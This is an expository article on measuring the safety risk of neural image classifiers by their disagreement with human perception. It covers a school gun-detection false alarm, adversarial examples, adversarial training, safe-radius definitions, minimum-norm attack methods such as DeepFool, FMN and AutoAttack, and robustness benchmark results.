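# Measuring the safety risk of image classifiers by their disagreement with human perception

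## How an image classifier decides, and how small changes can alter its decision

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9, "cat", or "firearm". Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs with a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure tunes on pictures people have labelled. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of new test pictures on which the network's label matches the human one. A network can do very well on a test set and still give absurd answers on pictures that differ only slightly from the ones in it, and these answers can hurt people when a label triggers an action. Research that began around 2013 therefore treats disagreement between a network and a human viewer as a safety risk and tries to measure it.

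Classifiers can also disagree with people about images that nobody has altered. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice and had been eating Doritos. Software from the security company Omnilert that searches the school cameras' footage for firearms raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and that three safety officials had looked at it and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Police came with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon.

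Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded that the bag alone had not set off the alert. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near the hip with an item sticking out slightly past the fingers. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, also cites the object's reflective properties and reports that four students who sued in November 2026 allege the software gave a 90 percent probability that a firearm was present.

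The people who looked at the image also disagreed with one another. Omnilert told reporters that its review team had verified the image as a firearm before passing it to the school system, whose staff then saw no weapon (BBC News, *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*). Comparing a classifier with human perception therefore requires as much care with the human judgments as with the classifier's output. The software was also not the only thing that failed, since the armed response followed from a missed message.

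It is hard to tell from the available figures how often such systems err. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school system required a police response. Matthews points out that the rest were not all mistakes, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. Missed weapons matter too. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school is suing Omnilert, claiming that its software missed the gunman's pistol. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

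### From pixel values to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale picture has one value, its brightness, and each pixel of a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. The common 8-bit format stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The values, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, *x*, so the picture is a point in a space with one dimension for each value.

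Three collections of labelled pictures supply most of the experiments in this field:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks often take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 values.

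A classifier with *K* classes is a function from the vector *x* to *K* scores, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, one per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. A further formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the scores 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for truck. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the network labels the photograph "cat". The *margin* is the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score, here 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5.

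These probabilities can be misleading because they have to sum to 1 over the listed classes. A digit classifier given a photograph of a teapot will still divide all its probability among the ten digits, and may put nearly all of it on one. An output of 0.9 only describes how the scores compare with each other. To find out whether the network is right nine times out of ten when it gives that output, somebody has to check it against data.

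As a picture changes, its point moves through the space and its scores change. The points where the top two scores are equal, and the margin is therefore zero, form the *decision boundary*. The label switches when a picture crosses it. A picture's distance from the boundary depends on both its margin and how fast the scores change with the pixel values, so a picture with a small margin is not necessarily close to the boundary.

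### How large is a change?

"Close" needs a definition. Take an original picture *x* and a changed picture *x′*, and subtract one from the other, value by value, to get the difference *δ* = *x′* − *x*. The *Lp norms* are a family of rules for boiling *δ* down to a single size. For *p* of 1 or more, the rule is to raise the absolute value of each entry to the power *p*, add up the results and take the *p*-th root. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest entry counts, which gives the L-infinity norm. (L0 breaks one of the mathematical rules for a norm, since doubling every change leaves it as it was, but everyone calls it one.)

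Suppose a picture has four pixels, with values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and someone changes them to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The difference is (3, 0, −4, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, 0, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 4 |

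A *norm ball* is the set of all pictures within a stated distance, the radius, of a given picture. The radius most often quoted for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. Within this radius, every value in the picture can change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 can become any of the 17 values from 112 to 128. If none of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values is near the ends of the scale, the ball contains 17 to the power 3,072 different pictures, a number with 3,780 digits and far too many to check one at a time.

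A radius can be interpreted only with its norm. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a framework for automated robustness tests, uses radii from 0.01 to 0.3 in L-infinity, from 0.1 to 2.0 in L2 and from 1 to 10 in L1. The balls these norms define differ in shape as well as scale. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, which is outside the L2 ball of radius 0.5 that researchers also use. But that L2 ball allows a single value to change by 127 steps of 1/255, while the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 allows at most 8.

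### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to a picture, measured in the L2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They found such changes reliably, and on some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not tell the altered picture from the original. Pictures like these, which the network labels differently from how a person would, became known as *adversarial examples*.

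Random sampling around a picture is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), so a network can pass many tests with random noise and still have adversarial examples close to the pictures tested. Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to mislead one network misleads another with a different design or different training data, so an attacker might not need access to the network under attack.

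In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such tiny changes matter. In a linear classifier, the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If every value with a positive weight is lowered by a small amount *ε*, and every value with a negative weight is raised by *ε*, each change reduces the margin. With *n* values and weights of average size *m*, the margin falls by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The effect on the margin therefore grows with *n*, while the L-infinity size of the change is still only *ε*.

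With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, an *ε* of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.02, the fall is about 1.9, enough to erase the margin of 1.5 in the cat example. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out. When the weights are all of similar size, the typical effect is then smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. This brings it to roughly 0.035, which is too small to change the label. This is also why random sampling rarely finds changes that alter the label.

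For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the slope of the training loss (a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability) and altered each image in a single step. On MNIST, with *ε* at 0.25, a maxout network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, at about 64 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. On ImageNet, a far smaller change, about the size of the smallest difference an 8-bit file can store, was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a picture.

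The linear account does not fully explain deep networks. Many of them divide the space of pictures into regions and apply a different linear rule in each. If the linear account were right, a picture and its adversarial version should sit in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with noticeably more boundaries between regions along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Adding up thousands of small pushes is still exact for linear classifiers, and it probably still gives the right intuition about high dimensions. But it does not justify predicting a deep network's behaviour across a whole norm ball from its slope at the centre.

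### Training against the attack

*Adversarial training* is the most widely studied defence. During training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current network, gives them the labels of the original pictures, and trains on them. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted ordinary and adversarial pictures equally, and the MNIST error under their attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 percent. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, which left the error at 86 to 90 percent.

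Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, as two problems with one inside the other:

minimise over *θ* the average of [ the maximum over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *y* for the correct label, *L* for the loss and *S* for the set of allowed changes, typically those inside an L-infinity ball. In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed change can make the classifier do badly on it.

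Nobody computes the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by increasing the loss in many small steps. They repeated this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all similar. This is decent evidence that the procedure finds about the highest loss that methods of its kind can find, though they concede that it does not rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that every run missed. Their best networks kept 89 percent accuracy on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. The networks also had to be larger than ordinary classification requires, because a boundary that stays away from every training picture has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the pictures by class.

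Results have since improved considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. It measured *robust accuracy*, the share of test images still classified correctly under every attack tried within a stated radius. Among 98 CIFAR-10 networks published between 2018 and 2024, the best reached 75.28 percent at the 8/255 radius. On unaltered pictures the same network scored 93.6 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary network. The adversarially trained network therefore mislabels about 6 pictures in 100 without an attack, and another 18 when an attacker can shift each value by up to eight steps.

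Part of the loss on unaltered pictures comes from the network's design. On this test the average gap is 12 points against the best ordinary network, but only 7.6 points against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, where the usual radius is only 4/255, the 30 networks compared averaged 73 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 47 percent under attack.

All these percentages depend on a region that researchers chose for convenience, a cube in pixel space. Mądry and colleagues meant their set of allowed changes to represent the pictures a person would find similar, and they left better notions of similarity to future work. The cube only roughly matches human perception. It excludes a picture shifted sideways by one pixel, which most people would consider the same picture, and at a large enough radius it includes pictures that people would label differently. The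 percentages therefore leave open how much a given network disagrees with people and how to measure that disagreement.

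## Safety risk defined as disagreement with a human observer

Ideally, an image classifier would give every picture the label a person would give it. A sorting program can be checked against a one-sentence specification, but image classifiers have no such specification because nobody can write human perception down as a formula. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this the main difficulty with image classification tasks, and they use a weaker specification instead.

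The definition starts with one picture and a region around it whose pictures people cannot tell apart, so all of them must have the same true class. The network's decision on the original picture is *safe* for this region if the network gives every picture in the region the same label, and unsafe otherwise. The user specifies the region, for simplicity as a norm ball, and the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches, bad camera angles or weather.

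This property, safety at a point, concerns a single decision, whereas accuracy is an average over many. A network with 99 percent accuracy may still be unsafe at a particular picture taken by a car's camera. A decision can also be safe by this definition but wrong, as when a network labels a stop sign "speed limit" and gives every other picture in the region the same label. The definition compares the network's answers only with one another, and a person's judgment is used only when the user picks the region.

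Huang and colleagues also define regions of activations, the numbers inside the network's hidden layers. They assume a human observer would judge the activations in such a region close enough to belong to the same class. This is harder to accept, because people look at images and don't make judgments about activations.

### Comparing the network's answer with the person's

Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, bring the person's answer into the definition itself, and they let both the network and the person be unsure. On the network's side, write *f*ⱼ(*x*) for the probability that the network gives class *j* on picture *x*, and let *k* be the most probable class. The labelling function is then:

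*l*(*x*) = *k* if *f*ₖ(*x*) exceeds every other class's probability by more than *ε*; otherwise *l*(*x*) = 0

The label 0 means "unsure" and applies when the gap between the top two class probabilities is below *ε*, a threshold the user sets. The cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, has a gap of 0.62, so its label is "cat" when *ε* is 0.1. If a change to the photograph moves the probabilities to 0.46, 0.41 and 0.13, the gap falls to 0.05 and the label becomes 0. With *ε* at 0.7, even the original photograph would be labelled 0, so the measured rate of unsure labels depends partly on the value of *ε*.

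The classifier is compared with the *human oracle*, *O*. For any picture *x*, *O*(*x*) is the label a person would give it, or 0 if the person cannot tell. Nobody can compute *O*, which stands for asking someone.

Now take a picture on which the two agree, so that *l*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) and neither is 0, and a changed version of it, *x′*. Three things can happen on each side, which makes nine combinations:

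| | People cannot tell | People keep their label | People switch to another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network unsure** | no error | uncertainty example | uncertainty example |
| **Network keeps its label** | adversarial example | no error | invariance example |
| **Network switches to another label** | adversarial example | adversarial example | no error |

Suppose the original is a handwritten 3. Three altered versions of it, one per column, cover the whole table.

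- Somebody adds faint speckle, and people still read a 3. If the network also outputs 3, there is no error. If it outputs 8, the picture is an adversarial example of the familiar sort. If no digit leads by more than *ε*, it is an uncertainty example.
- Somebody smears the ink until people cannot tell which digit it was. Here the network ought to be unsure too. Xu and colleagues count a confident 3 and a confident 8 alike as adversarial examples, because the network is sure of something that people are not.
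- Somebody redraws part of a stroke, and people now read a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such a picture by changing only 20 pixels. If the network still outputs 3, this is an invariance example. If it is unsure, this is an uncertainty example, since people have no trouble with the new digit. If it switches to another digit, the table shows no error.

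Researchers differ on which disagreements count as errors. Tramèr and colleagues also let their oracle put a picture into a "garbage class", but they only require the network to be right where people do assign a label, so the smeared digit would not count against it. That seems fair for a classifier that cannot decline to give a label, but less fair for one whose output triggers an action.

The table covers only changes of label. Xu and colleagues add *reachability examples*, in which the probability of some class *j* rises further than people would expect. Formally, *f*ⱼ(*x′*) is at least *f*ⱼ(*x*) + *ε*, where the user sets *ε* in advance. Suppose a classifier assigns "firearm" a probability of 10 percent in a picture of a school corridor, and a slight change in brightness raises this to 40 percent. With *ε* at 0.25, the brighter picture is a reachability example, even though "no weapon"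 is still the most probable label. This matters when software acts on a probability, such as by raising an alert at 35 percent. The human standard is weaker here than in the table, because people can report what they see in a picture but have no natural view on how far a softmax output should move. In practice, *ε* reflects the developer's judgement.

### The driver and the automated car

Xu and colleagues use the example of a car that does most of the driving, and hands control back to a human driver when necessary, to explain why the kinds of disagreement differ in how dangerous they are. An adversarial example makes the car act confidently on a wrong reading of the scene, or keep driving when the driver thinks it should hand over. An uncertainty example makes the car hand over in a scene that any driver would find easy. The driver has seen no reason for the car to struggle, has stopped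 paying attention and is not ready to take over, so the car's uncertainty could cause a crash even though it seems cautious.

They give no such case for invariance examples. An example would be a road sign changed from 80 to 30 that any driver would read as 30 but the car still reads as 80. A monitor that detects sudden changes in the car's readings would miss this error because the reading has not changed.

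*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) does not count uncertainty on attacked pictures as a failure. It proposes a contest in which a model must answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker wins only with a picture that every human judge finds unambiguous and that the model confidently assigns to the other class. The only limit on abstaining is that a model may do so on at most 20 percent of a set of ordinary pictures. A model that abstained on every attacked picture could therefore win the prize, although each abstention would be an uncertainty example according to the table above.

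How dangerous uncertainty examples are depends on what the system around the classifier can do after the model abstains, so nobody can work it out from the network alone. Brown and colleagues have in mind cases like a home assistant that can ask when it is unsure who should receive a message. A car at motorway speed, however, has no time to ask.

According to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), adversarial training does not explicitly control how a network ranks pictures by uncertainty, so robust accuracy can rise while the ranking gets worse. A system that passes its least certain pictures to a person would then pass on the wrong ones.

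### Three repairs

The table starts from a picture that the network and the person agree on, so it omits errors on unaltered images, such as the Baltimore County alert. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) excludes such cases on purpose. It uses human vision as the reference and counts any disagreement on the original image as an ordinary classification error. This sensibly avoids blaming an attacker for a mistake the network makes anyway, but a safety figure has to include ordinary errors too.

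A more surprising gap is the bottom right cell. With only two classes, a network and a person who both switch must end up agreeing again. With more classes they may not. If people now see a frog in what was a photograph of a cat, and the network labels it "dog", the table shows no error. For ten classes there are 9 × 9 = 81 ways for both to switch, and in 72 of them the two new labels differ. (These are combinations, not frequencies. Xu and colleagues themselves say only that no *obvious* error can be inferred in these cells.)

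A single rule fixes both problems. It counts an error whenever *l*(*x′*) differs from *O*(*x′*), that is, whenever the network and the person classify the same picture differently. It agrees with the table in the other eight cells, correctly divides the cases in the ninth, and also covers unaltered pictures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* uses a rule of this kind for its broadest notion of erroneous behaviour.

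Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) recommend the same rule in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, where they call it "error region", and show how much the choice of rule matters. Many researchers compare the network's answer on the changed picture with its answer on the original. This gives the same result only if the network was right about the original and small changes never alter the true label. Others compare the answer on the changed picture with the correct label of the original, which still requires that small changes never alter the true label, but not that the network was right about the original.

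The test case does not involve images. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever five features are all present, and a program has learned a rule that wrongly requires 50 features, including those five. A random input lacks about 25 of the 50, so it takes about 25 changes to flip the rule's answer to "yes", and the rule looks very robust. But the input lacks only two or three of the five features that matter. Adding those two or three makes the correct answer "yes", while the rule still gives "no". This failure is an invariance example, and comparing the rule's old and new answers cannot reveal it.

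*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually cannot measure the error-region version because they have no human labels for the changed pictures.

The remaining assumption is that there is one human answer. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) asked raters to judge 10,668 image-label pairs and allowed "Unable to tell" as an answer; 4,104 of the pairs came out as ambiguous. Contestants had picked these images expecting machines to get them wrong, so the share of ambiguous pairs is probably much lower among ordinary photographs.

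The simplest repair is a vote, but the result depends on the rule. Tramèr and colleagues accept a new label if more than 70 percent of their raters agree on it, while Brown and colleagues require unanimity and discard all other images. If eight people out of ten read a 5 and two read a 3, the digit is a 5 under the first rule and is discarded under the second. A failed vote also doesn't distinguish an image that made every viewer hesitate, which is what *O*(*x*) = 0 should mean, from one that half the viewers were certain was a 3 and half were certain was a 5.

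Another option is to keep all the votes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where a picture is genuinely ambiguous, the spread of people's labels is itself the ground truth and not a noisy reading of a single right answer. To express the spread as one number, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses normalised entropy:

*H* = −(1 / log *K*) × the sum over all classes of *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

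Here *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose class *i* and *K* is the number of classes. *H* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes fall evenly on all classes. With ten digits as the classes, an eight-to-two split between two digits gives about 0.22, and an even split gives 0.30. The entropy of the network's probabilities can be compared with *H*. Entropy ignores which classes are involved, so the two values can be identical even if people are split between 3 and 5 and the network's probabilities are split between 3 and 8.

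*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) instead weights errors so that a mistake counts more on a picture people agree about than on one they dispute. This is attractive for a safety measure because it still yields a single total. Its weakness is that people may disagree about the pictures that matter most, as Omnilert's reviewers and the school system's staff did.

### The safe radius, and why a norm ball replaces the person

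Once the user has chosen a kind of risk, Xu and colleagues measure it as a distance. The *safe radius* of a picture is the radius of the largest norm ball around it in which that risk does not occur. If the safe radius for adversarial examples is 0.1, the ball of that radius contains none and any larger ball contains at least one, but the radius does not show how many. Xu and colleagues look only inside an outer ball that the user specifies, so if the result equals that ball's radius, the true safe radius is at least that large.

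A picture has a separate safe radius for each kind of risk, and the labelling function implies an order between the radii for uncertainty and misclassification. Suppose a picture of a 3 changes gradually, in a straight line, until the network confidently outputs 8. The probabilities change continuously, so the top two classes tie at some point along the line, where the network counts as unsure. If people read a 3 throughout, the picture at that point is an uncertainty example, and it is closer to the original than the picture the network labels 8.

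Yet Xu and colleagues describe uncertainty examples as the harder kind to evaluate. This is because they measure uncertainty by a stricter definition than the labelling function's, looking for pictures on which the probabilities are nearly equal across all classes. A network that gives 3 and 8 a probability of 0.48 each is unsure according to the labelling function, but far from unsure by the stricter definition. A safe radius for uncertainty is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

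Xu and colleagues leave out the human oracle when they define a safe norm ball for adversarial examples. They require only that *l*(*x′*) = *l*(*x*) for every picture in the ball, which is essentially the 2016 definition again. They do this because people could not feasibly judge every picture. The raters in the study by Parrish and colleagues took 5.6 seconds on average over each image and label. At that speed, one person would need 65 days without a break to judge a million altered versions of a single picture, and a norm ball contains far more than a million.

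Researchers therefore assume that people would give the same label to every image within a small distance of the original. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) gives the usual justification, which is that for each norm there is some threshold below which no change is visible. Changes with a larger norm can also be invisible, such as shifting the picture sideways by one pixel.

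This assumption leaves only the middle column of the table. It excludes both pictures that people can no longer read and invariance examples. Xu and colleagues also write each risk in terms of the network's outputs alone, so they can calculate a safe radius for adversarial, uncertainty and reachability examples but not for invariance examples, even though these appear in their table.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues define *ε*\*(*x*) as the size of the smallest change that makes people assign a picture to a different class. If the ball's radius is larger than this, a network that keeps its label throughout the ball is wrong somewhere inside it. If the radius is smaller, the network may still fail on pictures outside the ball that people would label as before. Benchmarks normally apply one radius to all pictures, even though *ε*\* varies from picture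 to picture.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is at least as hard as solving the whole classification task. A distance is perfectly aligned with people if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to build a flawless classifier, which would give each new picture the label of the nearest example. However, this requirement is very strong, since it covers every pair of cat photographs, no matter how different they are. A norm ball requires only that people give the same label to every picture inside it, which is a reasonable assumption when the radius is small enough.

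## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

Nobody can read a picture's safe radius off the network, but every adversarial example puts a limit on it. If a network mislabels an altered version of a picture at a distance of 0.1, the safe radius cannot be larger than 0.1. A *minimum-norm attack* is a program that looks for the closest such version, which means trying to solve this problem:

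minimise ‖*δ*‖ₚ over all changes *δ* for which the network's label for *x* + *δ* is not *y*, and every value of *x* + *δ* lies between 0 and 1

Here ‖*δ*‖ₚ is the size of the change in the chosen Lp norm and *y* is the correct label. No formula gives the smallest change for a deep network, so attacks have to search for it, and they may return a change that is larger than necessary. They cannot return one smaller than the true minimum, because any change they return meets both conditions. The size of that change is therefore an upper bound on the safe radius, and a better attack can only lower it. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares an attack that finds nothing to a search for software bugs that finds none, since a bug may still be there.

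Keeping *y* fixed also means assuming that people would give the altered picture its original label, which becomes less likely as the change grows.

### An exact answer for linear classifiers

The smallest change that alters a linear classifier's decision can be calculated by hand, and attacks on deep networks repeat the same calculation many times. For example, suppose a picture has only two pixel values, *a* and *b*, and the classifier's margin is 3*a* − 4*b* + 0.5. At (0.5, 0.3), the margin is 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.8.

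The distance from there to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, depends on the norm. In L-infinity, both pixels can change by the full distance *t*, so lowering *a* by *t* and raising *b* by *t* reduces the margin by 7*t*. In L1, the sizes of the two changes must add up to *t*, so the margin falls most, by 4*t*, when only *b* changes, because its weight is larger in magnitude. In L2, the margin falls fastest directly against the weights, along (−3, 4), where a change of length *t* reduces it by √(9 + 16)*t* = 5*t*.

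| Norm | Fall in margin per unit of change | Distance to the boundary | Nearest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| L2 | 5 | 0.8 / 5 = 0.16 | (0.404, 0.428) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 0.8 / 7 ≈ 0.114 | (0.386, 0.414) |

The numbers 4, 5 and 7 are themselves norms of the weights (3, −4): the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms respectively. Mathematicians call the norm that goes in the denominator the *dual norm*. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1, and the general rule is:

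distance to the boundary = margin / dual norm of the weights

For the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with 3,072 weights of average size 0.02 and a margin of 1.5, the rule gives an L-infinity distance of about 0.024, or 6 steps of 1/255. (On the boundary itself the two classes tie, so an attacker has to go very slightly further. The rule also ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, which make no difference at this point but can increase the distance elsewhere.)

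### Three ways to search a deep network

DeepFool, one of the earliest minimum-norm attacks, treats the network as if it were linear around the current picture. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the class scores and their gradients, meaning how fast each score changes with each pixel value.
2. For every other class, divide the gap between its score and the current class's score by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to that class's boundary.
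3. Move the picture to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the label has not changed, start again from the new point.

In the two-pixel example, DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step. With a deep network, the boundary is curved and the estimates are inaccurate, so DeepFool needs several steps. Its weakness is that it stops at the first wrong label and never moves back towards the original picture.

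*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 queries per picture. A query is one pass through the network, either forwards to get the scores or backwards to get the gradient. Each attack was scored from 0 to 100 by how close its changes came to the smallest found by any attack. On CIFAR-10 in L2, one version of DeepFool used about 500 queries and scored 40.6, while the best attack used nearly all 2,000 and scored 92.9. DeepFool is fine for a quick check, but its distances are poor estimates of a safe radius.

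Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method, published in 2017, combines the size of the change and the wrong label in one quantity and uses a standard optimiser to make it small:

‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* × max(margin, 0)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second adds a penalty for as long as the network keeps its label. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the constant *c*. In the two-pixel example, with *c* at 0.05, the minimum lies at a distance of 0.125, where the margin is still 0.175 and the attack has failed. The smallest *c* that works is 0.064, which gives the exact answer, a distance of 0.16. For a deep network nobody knows the right *c* in advance, so the attack completes a run with one value, raises *c* if the run failed or lowers it if the run succeeded, and runs again.

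That takes a lot of computation. Most implementations default to 10,000 steps and several runs, which Cinà and colleagues had to cut to fit their limit on computation. The L-infinity version did especially badly, changing the label of only 86.2 percent of the pictures with no limit on the size of the changes. A working attack should succeed every time under that condition, so Cinà and colleagues treat any shortfall as a sign that something is wrong with the attack. The reduced number of steps may be partly responsible. The L-infinity norm is also hard to minimise this way because it depends only on the largest single change, so its gradient usually affects one pixel value at a time.

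The *fast minimum-norm attack* (FMN) has no constant to search for. It keeps a running radius, *ε*, and Mura and colleagues set out each round as follows:

- If the network mislabels the current picture, reduce *ε* by a few percent, and otherwise increase it. With an initial rate of 5 percent, a radius of 0.20 becomes 0.19 after a success and 0.21 after a failure.
- Change the picture in the direction that reduces the margin fastest for the chosen norm. In L-infinity this means moving every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
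- If the picture is now outside the ball of radius *ε*, bring it back to the ball, and cut off any values below 0 or above 1.

The rate and the step size shrink during the run, so the picture crosses the boundary back and forth in ever smaller steps. At the end, the attack returns the mislabelled picture closest to the original that it has produced. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, FMN was among the five best attacks for several norms on both datasets. Nearly all the leading attacks, including FMN, used only the direction of the gradient, and none of those ranked first used a fixed step size.

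### When the attack fails and the network looks safe

All three methods follow gradients, which can be uninformative in some networks. Suppose a developer multiplies every score of the network in the cat example by 100. The labels, the decision boundary and the safe radius don't change. But the gap between the "cat" and "dog" scores is now 150, and the softmax probability of "dog" is around 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the training loss also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it never changes the image, while an attack that follows the margin is unaffected.

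Researchers call this *gradient masking* or obfuscation. It can also come from components that have no useful gradient or from randomness inside the network. According to Mura and colleagues, several published defences that seemed to work had only masked their gradients.

Bad attack settings can have the same effect even without a defence. One of the strongest attacks is *auto-projected gradient descent* (APGD), a version of Mądry and colleagues' many-step attack that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10 in L1, the original code scored 90.9 in Cinà and colleagues' tests, while the version in a widely used library scored about 26. The library's version made five random starts by default instead of one, and it used up its queries before it reached small radii. On ImageNet in L-infinity, the original did worse, scoring 39.1 against 97 for another library's version, which used a different loss.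 Someone who ran only the weaker version in either comparison would have concluded that the networks were considerably safer than they are.

Mura and colleagues tune the attack to each network. Their program tries combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size rule, and searches for the settings of each that give the smallest median distance over a set of pictures. On 12 adversarially trained networks, it found smaller changes than the attacks they compared it with. The search has to be repeated for every new network.

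### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most researchers use a fixed package instead. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence at one stated radius and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. The first two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. Square uses the network's scores and not its gradients, so it still works when the gradients are masked.

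RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally restrict it to defences that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying a picture, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. In their tutorial, a plain many-step attack on an ordinary entry leaves 58 percent of 50 test pictures correctly classified, while a stronger test using two of AutoAttack's four attacks leaves 52 percent.

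In spring 2026, the best robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 was 73.71 percent at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, from a network that scored 93.68 percent on unaltered images. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the best listed accuracy was 84.97 percent. For ImageNet, the best was 59.68 percent at an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

Some published results missing from the leaderboard are higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 74.97 percent in L-infinity and 86.06 percent in L2 for CIFAR-10 at the same radii. Wu, Song and colleagues used a transformer, a type of network that had previously done worse than others on small datasets, and trained it mostly on artificially generated pictures. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0 percent in L-infinity for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a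 billion images.

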